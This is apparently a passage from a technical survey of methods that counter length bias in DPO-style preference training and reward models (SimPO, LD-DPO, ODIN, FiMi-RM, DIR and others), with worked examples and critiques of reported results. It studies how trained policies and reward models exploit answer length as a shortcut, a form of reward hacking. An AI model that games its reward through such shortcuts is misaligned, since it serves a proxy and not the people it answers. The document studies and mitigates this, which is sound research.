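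SimPO's answers were still over 20 per cent longer than DPO's on both models. The paper argues that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. For the Mistral instruct model, however, the length-controlled rate is 32.1 per cent, which is lower than the raw rate of 34.8 per cent.

The paper also reports the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, whose correlation was about the same as the starting model's. This is weak evidence about output length, since DPO had a higher correlation than full SimPO but produced shorter answers.

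In a later test on Llama 3 instruct, with preference pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, SimPO and DPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5 per cent. SimPO's answers were shorter, averaging 1,777 characters to DPO's 2,000, so it led by 53.7 to 48.2 per cent after length control. However, the SimPO model's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4 per cent, a loss the win rate did not reveal. Halving the learning rate kept accuracy at 77.0 per cent but lowered the length-controlled win rate to 44.6 per cent.

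### Why a constant margin cannot separate length from quality

A target margin is the same whichever answer is longer. Consider two kinds of pair. In one, the answers are equally long and 75 per cent of annotators prefer the more accurate. In the other, the answers are equally good and 75 per cent prefer the one that is 100 tokens longer. If the model can set every score gap freely, the best gaps are:

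| Why 75 per cent prefer the answer | No margin | Target margin of 1 | Length margin, α = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is more accurate | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| It is 100 tokens longer | 1.10 | 1.78 | 0 |

The target margin scales up the length bias and the reward for accuracy equally. The length margin affects only the second kind of pair, where the preference in the example comes entirely from bias.

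In *SimPO*'s experiments, increasing the target margin kept raising accuracy on held-out pairs, but the length-controlled win rate rose and then fell, so held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the margin. Larger margins also lowered the probability of the chosen answers.

The paper later added each part to ordinary DPO, keeping the reference policy. Length-normalised DPO averages the log ratios instead of summing them:

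loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)]/|chosen| − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]/|rejected|)

Length normalisation raised the Mistral base model's controlled win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent, nearly matching SimPO, but lowered the instruct model's from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent. The researchers note that the base model's training data had a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected answers in the instruct data had similar lengths. However, Chen and colleagues saw little length imbalance in the same base dataset, UltraFeedback. A target margin barely changed the base model's rate, at 15.2 per cent, and lowered the instruct model's to 23.0 per cent. DPO already contains a margin for each pair, the difference between the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two answers, which may be why adding a constant did not help.

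### Discounting the end of the longer answer

LD-DPO, the method of *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, counts every token up to the length of the shorter answer in full and gives the remaining tokens of the longer one a weight w between 0 and 1:

adjusted log π(y) = sum over the shared length + w · sum over the extra tokens

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at w = 0 the extra tokens don't count. In the example with a log ratio of 0.02 per token, w = 0.5 reduces the 200-token answer's total from 4 to 3, if the discount also applies to the reference policy.

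The paper defines the discount for the policy's likelihood, and anyone reproducing the method should check how the code treats the reference likelihood. If only the policy's is discounted, the two no longer cancel at the start of training. With an average log-probability of −1 per token, 100 extra tokens, w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the longer answer would start with an implicit reward of 5, the same effect as a length margin with α = 0.05.

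The researchers trained six models on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | DPO | R-DPO (length margin) | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 6.7 (266) | 7.6 (198) | 7.3 (246) | 10.4 (208) |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 25.5 (487) | 26.3 (461) | 26.4 (471) | 28.2 (449) |
| Llama 3 8B base | 12.6 (235) | 12.2 (155) | 10.0 (194) | 16.8 (144) |
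| Llama 3 8B instruct | 40.2 (393) | 41.1 (318) | 39.1 (374) | 44.0 (308) |
| Qwen2 7B base | 10.2 (204) | 8.8 (168) | 12.1 (181) | 12.1 (155) |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 35.6 (437) | 38.9 (365) | 35.1 (430) | 40.9 (356) |

LD-DPO's answers were 8 to 39 per cent shorter than DPO's. The length margin shortened answers nearly as much, so LD-DPO's advantage over it is a higher win rate. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tried ten values of w for LD-DPO but list only one value of α, 0.05, for the length margin. For Llama 3 instruct on Arena-Hard, LD-DPO won 28.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 27.6 per cent, and LD-DPO's answers were 13 per cent shorter.

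For Llama 3 instruct, answers became much shorter as the weight w fell from 1 to 0.5 and changed little below that. Scores peaked at 0.5, and their decline at lower weights suggests that the extra text carried some information about quality. The best weight was 0.3 for the Llama 2 chat model, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. The researchers infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length, though they base this on only three models. Outputs were about 350 tokens long when only the chosen or only the rejected answers were discounted, and 308 when both were.

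LD-DPO discounts tokens based on their position in an answer, regardless of their content. If a mathematical solution is longer than the answer it is compared with and ends with a necessary check, LD-DPO discounts the check but gives full weight to an equally long opening of pleasantries.

### LMPO's length-controlled margin

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, keep SimPO's averaged reward but replace the constant with a margin that depends on the policy's current probabilities:

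m = (1 − p(chosen)) · (1 − (p(chosen) − p(rejected))⁵)

To compute p(y), LMPO multiplies the answer's average log-probability per token by the pair's mean length divided by the answer's own length, then exponentiates the result. Suppose two answers of 200 and 100 tokens both average −1 per token. The multipliers are 0.75 and 1.5, so p is 0.47 for the longer answer and 0.22 for the shorter. The margin m is 0.53 if the longer answer was chosen and 0.78 if the shorter one was. As with a length margin, training pushes harder on preferences for shorter answers. LMPO then standardises m, using its mean and standard deviation over training, and multiplies it by a weight λ.

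On the Mistral base model, raising λ from 0.05 to 1.0 shortened answers from 1,751 to 1,351 characters. The raw win rate barely changed, from 14.6 to 14.9 per cent, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.1 to 20.9 per cent. This was higher than the 17.7 per cent from the team's own SimPO run, but lower than the 21.5 per cent that SimPO's developers had reported.

In the ablation on the Llama 3 base model, removing the length multiplier shortened Arena-Hard answers from an average of 1,114 to 843, which is harder to reconcile with the method's purpose. The win rate also fell, from 30.1 to 27.9 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute LMPO's unusually long answers here to a tokeniser fault that duplicates the marker at the start of a text, but one extra token per answer could not account for a gap that large. They also acknowledge weak results on GSM8K. The weight λ evidently affects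 length, but the experiments don't show that the length multiplier is the reason.

### Margins that follow the current score gap

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which sets a margin for each pair during training. It gives larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates widely and smaller ones to pairs with a narrow gap, on the assumption that narrow gaps often reflect unreliable labels. A penalty keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. Applied to SimPO on the Mistral instruct model, γ-PO raised the controlled win rate by 6.5 points and the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.7 to 22.9 per cent.

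*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) does nearly the opposite, applying no margin to pairs the policy already ranks correctly and a large one to misranked pairs. It keeps SimPO's length-averaged reward. Deng, Feng and Lei argue that a constant margin wastes gradient on correctly ranked pairs. For a pair with a score gap of 0.5, for example, a margin of 1 raises the gradient weight from 0.38 to 0.62.

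Neither rule uses length, but either could affect length bias through the pairs it weights more heavily. If the longer answer tends to win in the pairs with the widest gaps, as Singhal and colleagues found for reward models, γ-PO would strengthen the preference for longer answers. AMaPO would put more weight on pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. This helps if the model is relying on length and the label is right, but does harm if the annotator picked a padded answer.

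Deng and colleagues also treat ranking by average and by total log-probability as equivalent for most methods of this kind. For SimPO's reward, the two rankings can differ when responses have different lengths. In the earlier pair, the first response ranks higher by average (−1.0 against −1.2) but lower by total (−200 against −120), so an audit should state which ranking it uses.

### Uncertainty-normalised margins

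Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September, combine a preference-strength margin with a learned scale q for each prompt:

loss = −log σ((Δ implicit reward − m(grade)) / q(prompt))

A large q makes the loss less sensitive to that prompt's pairs. To learn q, the researchers train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compare each policy's implicit rewards on its remaining prompts with the margins. A small network then predicts a q between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. The length-normalised version averages the log ratios over tokens, both when fitting q and when training the final policy.

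The paper proves that variation in length can distort q. Suppose two prompts have the same margin and the same average answer length, 8 tokens, but answers to the first have 6 or 12 tokens and answers to the second have 7 or 10. Suppose also that both answers in any pair are equally long and that the averaged reward difference always equals the margin. Summed differences still vary with length, so they scatter around the margin, more widely for the first prompt. A larger q reduces the scatter and lowers the average loss. Fitting q to sums gives the first prompt a scale above 1 and the second a scale below 1, although the prompts differ only in how much their answer lengths vary. Fitting it to averages gives both a scale of 1.

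Khorasani and colleagues note that this result does not prove that more variable lengths always raise q, that the effect is common in real data, that q measures annotators' uncertainty, or that length normalisation improves the answers. It also cannot show whether a model prefers the longer of two answers, because the answers in each pair have the same length.

Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, measured win rates against ordinary DPO:

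| Method | Win rate against DPO | Length relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log ratios, graded margin | 54.8% | 1.00 |
| Summed log ratios, graded margin, learned scale | 55.8% | 1.02 |
| Averaged log ratios, graded margin | 56.6% | 0.99 |
| Averaged log ratios, graded margin, learned scale | 65.3% | 0.96 |
| SimPO | 58.9% | 0.97 |

Averaging alone added less than two points, well within the error of about 3.4 points either way. Most of the gain appeared when the researchers combined averaging with the learned scale. The comparison is confounded because the scale in the second row came from a smaller model's auxiliary policies. Each result comes from one training run, and the judge was a Skywork reward model. Fein and colleagues found that models in this family penalise verbose correct solutions. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the controlled win rates were 21.6 per cent for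 the full method, 17.8 without the learned scale, 16.4 for DPO and 15.3 for SimPO.

### What each method assumes about length

| Method | Treatment of extra tokens | Assumption about length |
|---|---|---|
| Length margin | Offsets a fixed amount per token | Each extra token adds equally to annotators' preference |
| SimPO, length-normalised DPO | Average over the answer | Extra text of the same average probability or log ratio should earn nothing |
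| LD-DPO | Reduced weight beyond the shorter answer | A fixed share of the signal in those tokens reflects verbosity |
| LMPO | Margin depends on the ratio of lengths | Relative length matters more than the number of extra tokens |
| Constant target margin, γ-PO, AMaPO | None in the margin | None beyond those of the underlying reward |

Averaging does not remove a length bias from the labels. If annotators' bias adds 0.4 to the score gap in favour of an answer that is 100 tokens longer, SimPO with β = 2 can fit this by raising the longer answer's average log-probability by 0.2 relative to the other's. Reproducing the bias still lowers the loss, whereas a length margin with α = 0.004 would account for the 0.4 gap. Averaging instead changes how much each token counts, so each token of a 400-token rejected answer gets a quarter of the weight in the gradient that it would get in a 100-token one.

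### Use in open training recipes

Tülu 3, the post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024, uses length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference policy and has no target margin. Its developers chose this loss after it did better than ordinary DPO and SimPO in a comparison. Because the two Mistral models gave opposite results, a developer with different data should repeat that comparison.

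Switching from sums to averages also requires a much larger β, because dividing by length shrinks the rewards. Khorasani and colleagues multiplied their β of 0.05 by the median answer length in the training pairs, 364.5 tokens, which gave 18.2. This keeps the rewards on a similar scale for answers of typical length, but it doesn't hold the policy equally close to the reference.

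## Penalising the link between reward and length

A developer using a length margin has to choose α before training starts, and the preference data don't determine the right value. With a penalty term, the developer instead specifies a property that the trained reward should have, usually zero correlation with length, and the size of the correction is learned during training. The developer still has to decide whether zero is the right target.

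### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs instead of one. Each is a linear layer, or head, that reads the same internal state. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and training fits their sum to the preferences:

ranking loss = −log σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L)

This loss alone doesn't determine how to divide a preference between the heads, because moving any amount from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged. A second term does that:

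correlation loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. If it is 0.1 for the quality head and 0.9 for the length head, the loss is −0.8. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q has no linear relation to length and r_L equals k times the number of tokens, plus a constant. Substituting this r_L into the ranking loss gives −log σ(Δr_Q + k(chosen length − rejected length)), which is the length margin with α = k, so ODIN resembles a length margin whose size is learned during training.

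The third term, the orthogonality loss, is the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, |w_Q · w_L|. Minimising it pushes the two heads to use different directions in the internal state. Even with perpendicular weights, the scores can still be correlated if the features along those directions are correlated, so this term can't replace the correlation loss.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the penalties without measuring anything. To prevent this, ODIN uses weight normalisation, which represents a weight vector's direction separately from its size. The standard form of that technique also trains the size, so anyone reproducing the method should check that the code keeps it away from zero. The full loss adds the correlation losses over the chosen and the rejected answers and the orthogonality loss, each with a weight of 1. After training, ODIN discards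 the length head and uses r_Q alone as the reward.

### Near-zero correlation and a 37-point gap

The researchers trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On test data, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03. Kendall's τ, which measures the correlation between rankings, was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. ODIN's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2 per cent compared with 70.1.

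The accuracy split looks less complete. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 66 per cent of the test pairs, so the two accuracies can also be used to calculate how often each model scores the longer answer higher, as shown in the last column.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter | Scores the longer answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
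| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

Even with a correlation near zero, ODIN favours the longer answer more often than the annotators did. Biased labels can't explain the remaining gap of 37 points, because they would produce a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose the two answers are equally good on average, and annotators judge quality perfectly but add a bonus for length that makes the longer one win 66 per cent of the time. A reward that measured quality exactly would then agree with them on 76 per cent of pairs where they chose the longer answer and on every pair where they chose the shorter one, since a shorter answer would have to be clearly better to win despite the bonus. The quality head therefore still favours length within a prompt, either because the longer answers are better or because some of the bias remains.

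This can happen because ODIN computes its correlation across prompts. An answer's length can be written as M + d, where M is the typical length for its prompt and d is the answer's departure from it. Suppose the reward contains the term b·d − a·M, which adds b for each extra token within every prompt. If M and d are unrelated, this term's covariance with length is b·var(d) − a·var(M), which is zero when a = b·var(d)/var(M). If M has a standard deviation of 200 tokens and d has one of 100, a only has to be b/4. The −a·M part cancels in the ranking loss, so satisfying the penalty this way doesn't reduce accuracy.

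Subtracting a fitted trend after training has the same weakness. On school mathematics, Lamparth and colleagues found that the subtraction strengthened the within-prompt correlation for all four recent reward models they tested.

### Score against length after PPO and ReMax

To test the policies, ODIN's researchers used PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no value model and compares each answer's reward with that of the policy's most predictable answer. GPT-4 compared the results with Vicuna's own answers on 300 open-ended prompts, in both orders, and the researchers computed a win score:

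win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons

A result of 120 wins, 90 losses and 90 ties gives a win score of 60. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, the researchers trained many policies with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and compared the best scores at each length (the Pareto front).

ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's for both algorithms at every length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's answers average 220. The ordinary model was helped by reward clipping, length penalties and a larger search over settings. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates a front, more so with more runs, so the comparison if anything favoured the ordinary model. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token during reinforcement learning also raised the ordinary model's front, but not as far as ODIN's. *ODIN* points out that the right penalty keeps changing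 as the policy's answers change. Raising the KL coefficient also kept answers short, but it held the policy close to Vicuna and lowered the score.

In the human study, eight college students compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies at average lengths of about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, using 60 prompts at each length. The students preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, by a wider margin as length increased. With 60 prompts and a third of the comparisons tied, a win score has a standard error of about ten points, so the agreement across lengths is better evidence than any one result. The researchers also instructed the students to value brevity and directness, which may have favoured a policy whose responses had less padding at the same length. On four standard benchmarks, the policies differed by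 about a point or less.

### What full decorrelation costs

If longer answers are partly better, removing all correlation with length also removes some of the reward for quality. Let z be length in standard deviations from its mean, and let c be everything else that makes an answer good, independent of length and with variance 0.75. Suppose that

quality = c + 0.5z

reward = c + 0.8z

Quality has variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the reward has variance 0.75 + 0.64 = 1.39. Their covariance is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.15, so their correlation is 1.15/√1.39 = 0.975. Removing all of the reward's correlation with length leaves c, whose correlation with quality is 0.75/√0.75 = 0.866. Subtracting only the excess length term, 0.3z, from the reward raises its correlation with quality to 1.

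The next table shows the effect on best-of-16, assuming c and z are normally distributed. Quality and length are in standard deviations above the average answer.

| Reward | Correlation with quality | Quality of the selected answer | Length of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, c + 0.8z | 0.975 | 1.72 | 1.20 |
| Fully decorrelated, c | 0.866 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Excess removed, c + 0.5z | 1 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

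In this example, the biased reward selects better answers than the fully decorrelated one, and would do so until its weight on length exceeded 1.5, three times the correct weight. If the correct weight were zero, full decorrelation would be the right choice. As with the choice of α, preference labels alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Reinforcement learning weakens this argument against full removal, because it can push answers beyond the lengths for which the equations hold. Suppose quality stops improving at z = 2 and the policy reaches z = 5. Length then adds 1 to quality, but it adds 4 to the uncorrected reward and 2.5 to the "excess removed" reward. It adds nothing to the decorrelated reward, which therefore does not push the policy towards longer answers. A developer who uses a reward model for best-of-N on ordinary answers has less reason to remove all of the length effect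 than one who trains a policy against the model for a long time.

### A second model that learns the shortcut

Before ODIN, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) split the reward in two without measuring length, in *Loose lips sink ships*. They train two reward models together as a product of experts, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one. If the main expert gives an answer a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other gives it 70 per cent, the products are 0.42 for a win and 0.12 for a loss, so the combined probability is 0.42/0.54, or 78 per cent. For Bradley–Terry models, this is the same as adding the two score gaps, as ODIN does.

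The second expert is meant to absorb the length bias. It is a small model (560 million parameters, against 7 billion for the main one) with a higher learning rate. Random noise added to its inputs obscures their meaning. When it already scores the chosen answer higher, the main expert has less to learn from that pair. After training, the researchers discard the small expert and run PPO on the main one.

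The method reduced the correlation between reward and length for each of three base models, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. PPO was then run from the Alpaca model on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and it lengthened answers by 34 per cent with an ordinary reward and by 14 per cent with the main expert. Human judges preferred the policy trained with the main expert to ordinary PPO in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred it in 59.6 per cent. These margins are modest, but they are more convincing because any preference for longer answers would have counted against this policy.

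However, nothing in the loss ensures that the small expert learns only length. In tests with BLOOMZ models, it ranked about 66.7 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 67.1 to 67.5 per cent for the main expert. Always picking the longer answer would be right on only about 58 per cent of pairs in a version of the same dialogues, so the "bias-only" expert must have learned much besides length, and discarding it may throw away useful information. Shen and colleagues also trained policies on the small expert alone. On one of the two datasets, both of their debiased reward models scored the resulting answers above those of the policy trained on the main expert; on the other, the two models disagreed. They describe the method as reducing length bias, but not necessarily eliminating it.

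### Fitting a curve instead of a line

A reward can depend on length without being linearly correlated with it. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, yet length completely determines the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (ACL, July 2026) presents a method, FiMi-RM, that learns the shape of the relation between length and reward before removing it.

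Training has three stages. The first 480 steps use the ordinary loss and let the bias develop. For the next 240, the reward model stays fixed while a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters, which sees only an answer's length, learns to produce a number f(length) that correlates as closely as possible with the reward. In the last 218 steps, the two models take turns, eight steps at a time, and the reward model's loss becomes

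loss = −log σ(Δr) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

The correlation between the reward and f is highest when f follows the average reward at each length. The penalty therefore discourages any slope or bend in that average. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly.

The researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. They compared FiMi-RM to a fixed length penalty and to ODIN. Annotators had chosen the longer answer in 58 per cent of test pairs. As before, the "longer scored higher" columns are calculated from the two accuracies.

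| Reward model | Qwen: chosen longer | Qwen: chosen shorter | Qwen: longer scored higher | Gemma: chosen longer | Gemma: chosen shorter | Gemma: longer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

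FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap while keeping overall accuracy within a point of the ordinary model's. It favours the longer answer about as often as annotators did, or slightly less often. How often it should do so depends on how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers was bias.

The policies also improved. The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against the starting model, with average length in characters in brackets. For DPO, the researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs.

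| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 (638) | 62.9 (756) | 58.6 (1,089) | 57.4 (1,135) |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2 (620) | 62.7 (712) | 57.7 (980) | 57.8 (1,077) |
| ODIN | 71.4 (512) | 63.5 (684) | 58.9 (1,044) | 58.0 (905) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 (543) | 66.7 (534) | 62.2 (757) | 59.5 (773) |

Two of the four gains over ODIN are around three points, and the other two are within sampling error. FiMi-RM had its largest effect with GRPO, which trains the policy directly on the reward. The controlled win rate rose from 58.8 to 67.4 per cent and the raw win rate from 72.7 to 75.9, while average length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters. That experiment did not include ODIN.

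The curve may contribute little. With a straight line in place of the small network, best-of-8 with Qwen still reached 71.7 per cent, less than a point below the full method and almost the same as ODIN. A correlation with a straight-line function of length is the same as a correlation with length, so this variant amounts to an ordinary correlation penalty added late in training. A polynomial fit did worse, at 67.1 per cent. FiMi-RM also gives the reward model about 590 updates rather than 938, which cuts training time by a quarter but means that the ordinary model had more time to learn shortcuts.

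### Penalising information about length

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that correlation penalties capture only linear relations. Their method, DIR, which they presented at ICLR in 2026, penalises mutual information instead. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

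Predicting an exact token count from a model's internal state is hard, so DIR uses a yes-or-no label b for whether the chosen answer is the longer one. A small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers. The penalty compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits the labels of all pairs j in the batch:

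penalty = average over pairs i of [log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | Δh_i)]

Suppose half the chosen answers are longer and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The first term is log 0.9 = −0.11, the second is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. This quantity is an upper bound on the mutual information when the classifier is accurate, and a loose one, since a yes-or-no label carries at most 0.69. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to defeat it. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would reward the model for revealing length. The sign above matches its description.)

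DIR compares the two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can't satisfy it by lowering every score on prompts with long answers. A model could do that to satisfy a penalty on the correlation between reward and length across prompts. However, DIR's variable b doesn't distinguish a length difference of 5 tokens from one of 500.

The measured reduction in bias is small. On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods tested. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer3 data with artificial flattery added, DIR raised accuracy on hard comparisons, where the faulty answer is written in a more elaborate style, from 39.9 to 44.3 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy on easy comparisons fell only from 89.0 to 88.7 per cent, so DIR had not just replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one against them.

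After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR's policy averaged 66.2 per cent on nine benchmarks, against 62.8 for the baseline. Most of that gain comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the score went from 32.6 to 55.9. Without it, the averages are 67.5 and 66.6. On Arena-Hard, the policy beat the baseline in 54.3 per cent of comparisons with shorter answers, 679 tokens instead of 754. Li and colleagues also added the penalty to DPO and compared it with the length margin of Park and colleagues:

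| Arena-Hard win rate (average tokens) | DPO | DPO with length margin | DPO with DIR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 model without preference training | 38.6% (437) | 41.0% (407) | 45.3% (405) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1% (701) | 46.6% (691) | 49.1% (685) |

Both corrections shorten answers by about the same amount, so DIR's advantage is its higher win rate. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, which makes the 2.5-point difference in the second row inconclusive.

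### Matching the whole distribution of rewards

An average can be flat while the spread of rewards changes with length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into length bins and penalise any difference between the bins' reward distributions. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity function k:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

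Here a and a′ are rewards drawn from one bin, and b and b′ from another. Suppose every reward in the first bin is 0, while half the rewards in the second are −1 and half are 1. The two bins have the same average, so neither a correlation penalty nor FiMi-RM's curve detects the difference between them. With k(a, b) = e^(−(a−b)²/2), E[k(a, a′)] is 1, E[k(b, b′)] is 0.57 and E[k(a, b)] is 0.61, so MMD² is 0.35.

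The researchers want counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's reward would stay the same if only its length changed. Training on that directly would require matched answers that differ only in length. Under their causal assumptions, an invariant reward must also be independent of length, so they penalise dependence instead, while stating that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Without those assumptions, an invariant reward may still depend on length. If thoroughness makes answers both longer and better, a reward can respond to thoroughness alone and still correlate with length.

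One of their two variants applies the penalty to all answers together, and the other applies it separately to chosen and rejected answers. This choice affects how much of the labels' preference for length remains. For example, a reward might give 1 to every chosen answer and −1 to every rejected one, where the chosen answer is longer in 65 per cent of pairs. The longer answers then average 0.3 and the shorter ones −0.3, so the joint penalty is above zero. The separate penalty is zero, because length makes no difference to the reward among chosen answers or among rejected ones. ODIN's correlation losses and DIR's label have the same property. Such penalties avoid some of the harm of full decorrelation, but they leave in place any bias the annotators had.

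In the length experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3 8B policies with PPO on Alpaca data and plotted win score against length. Both variants did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The researchers also ranked 50 answers to each prompt and found that stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. Most of the other papers lack this kind of within-prompt check, but without an independent measure of quality, it can't show whether the penalties reduced length bias or overcorrected for it.

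Li and colleagues warn that forcing distributions to match can collapse the scores of answers that differ in substance. This risk is clearer in their experiments on biases other than length. In film reviews where training had tied positive labels to one topic, the separate penalty reduced the measured bias for reviews that mention music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on them fell from 74.0 to 55.7 per cent, not far above chance for two labels. This looks like such a collapse. The joint penalty left more bias (9.5) but raised accuracy to 88.4 per cent.

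### Guarantees from representation learning

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when the spurious part of an answer can be separated from the rest. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and that some of these variables depend on an observed attribute S, such as length. They call the largest set of hidden variables that does not depend on S "bias-free".

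Their first theorem covers the case in which S is known. It assumes that the text uniquely determines the hidden variables, and that S influences the dependent ones enough that the probability of any event involving them differs between at least two values of S. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of text and S recovers the bias-free variables, up to a reversible transformation. A reward trained on those variables alone contains no information about S.

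For length, that guarantee is weaker than the word "bias-free" suggests, because the definition requires independence from S even when S is related to quality. If complete answers tend to be long, completeness depends on S, and the method removes it. In the earlier example, the theorem would give c, with its correlation of 0.866, instead of the quality score c + 0.5z.

The second result requires several annotators with different habits, but no measure of the spurious attribute. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, that these functions vary enough, that every annotator uses all the bias-free variables, and that no spurious variable influences every annotator. Under these assumptions, the bias-free variables are the ones that all annotators share. The last assumption is the doubtful one for length. If every annotator favours length itself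 to some extent, the method cannot distinguish that preference from a shared standard of quality.

Ng and colleagues train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the text while penalising dependence between the bias-free part and S. They then fit the reward to the bias-free part. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an R² of 0.83. On text, the method's worst accuracy across different strengths of a flattery cue was 63 per cent, against 54 for the MMD penalty and 47 for an ordinary reward model. The experiments don't include length.

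*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a similar design and does report on length. It splits the internal state into two parts and computes the reward from only one. An adversarial head predicts the reward from the other part, and training makes that prediction fail, so that useful information moves to the part used for the reward. Removing the adversarial head made the reward more sensitive to length on mathematical problems and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on familiar data and 4.1 points on unfamiliar data.

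## Penalties that constrain the reward without naming length

A correlation penalty requires the developer to know that length is the problem. Other penalties limit the average or size of the rewards, or preserve the internal states that produce them, without measuring length. They can change a length bias only indirectly, by penalising the model more for relying on length than for relying on quality.

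### Reward centring

The Bradley–Terry loss ignores any shift that affects all answers to a prompt equally, so two reward models trained on the same pairs can give one answer very different scores. This causes trouble when a developer combines several models by taking their median or lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed the level by penalising the sum of the two scores in each pair, with a small weight η:

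loss = −log σ(Δr) + η(chosen score + rejected score)²

The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for training language models, describes the centring penalty as off by default and gives 0.01 as an example weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends centring to stabilise reinforcement learning and lists corrections for length bias separately.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.002 per token and ignores everything else. Answers of 300 and 200 tokens score 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from both gives 0.1 and −0.1, which sum to 0. The penalty is then zero, but the longer answer still leads by 0.2. A model that can learn a suitable shift for each prompt can therefore bring the penalty to zero and keep its whole length bonus.

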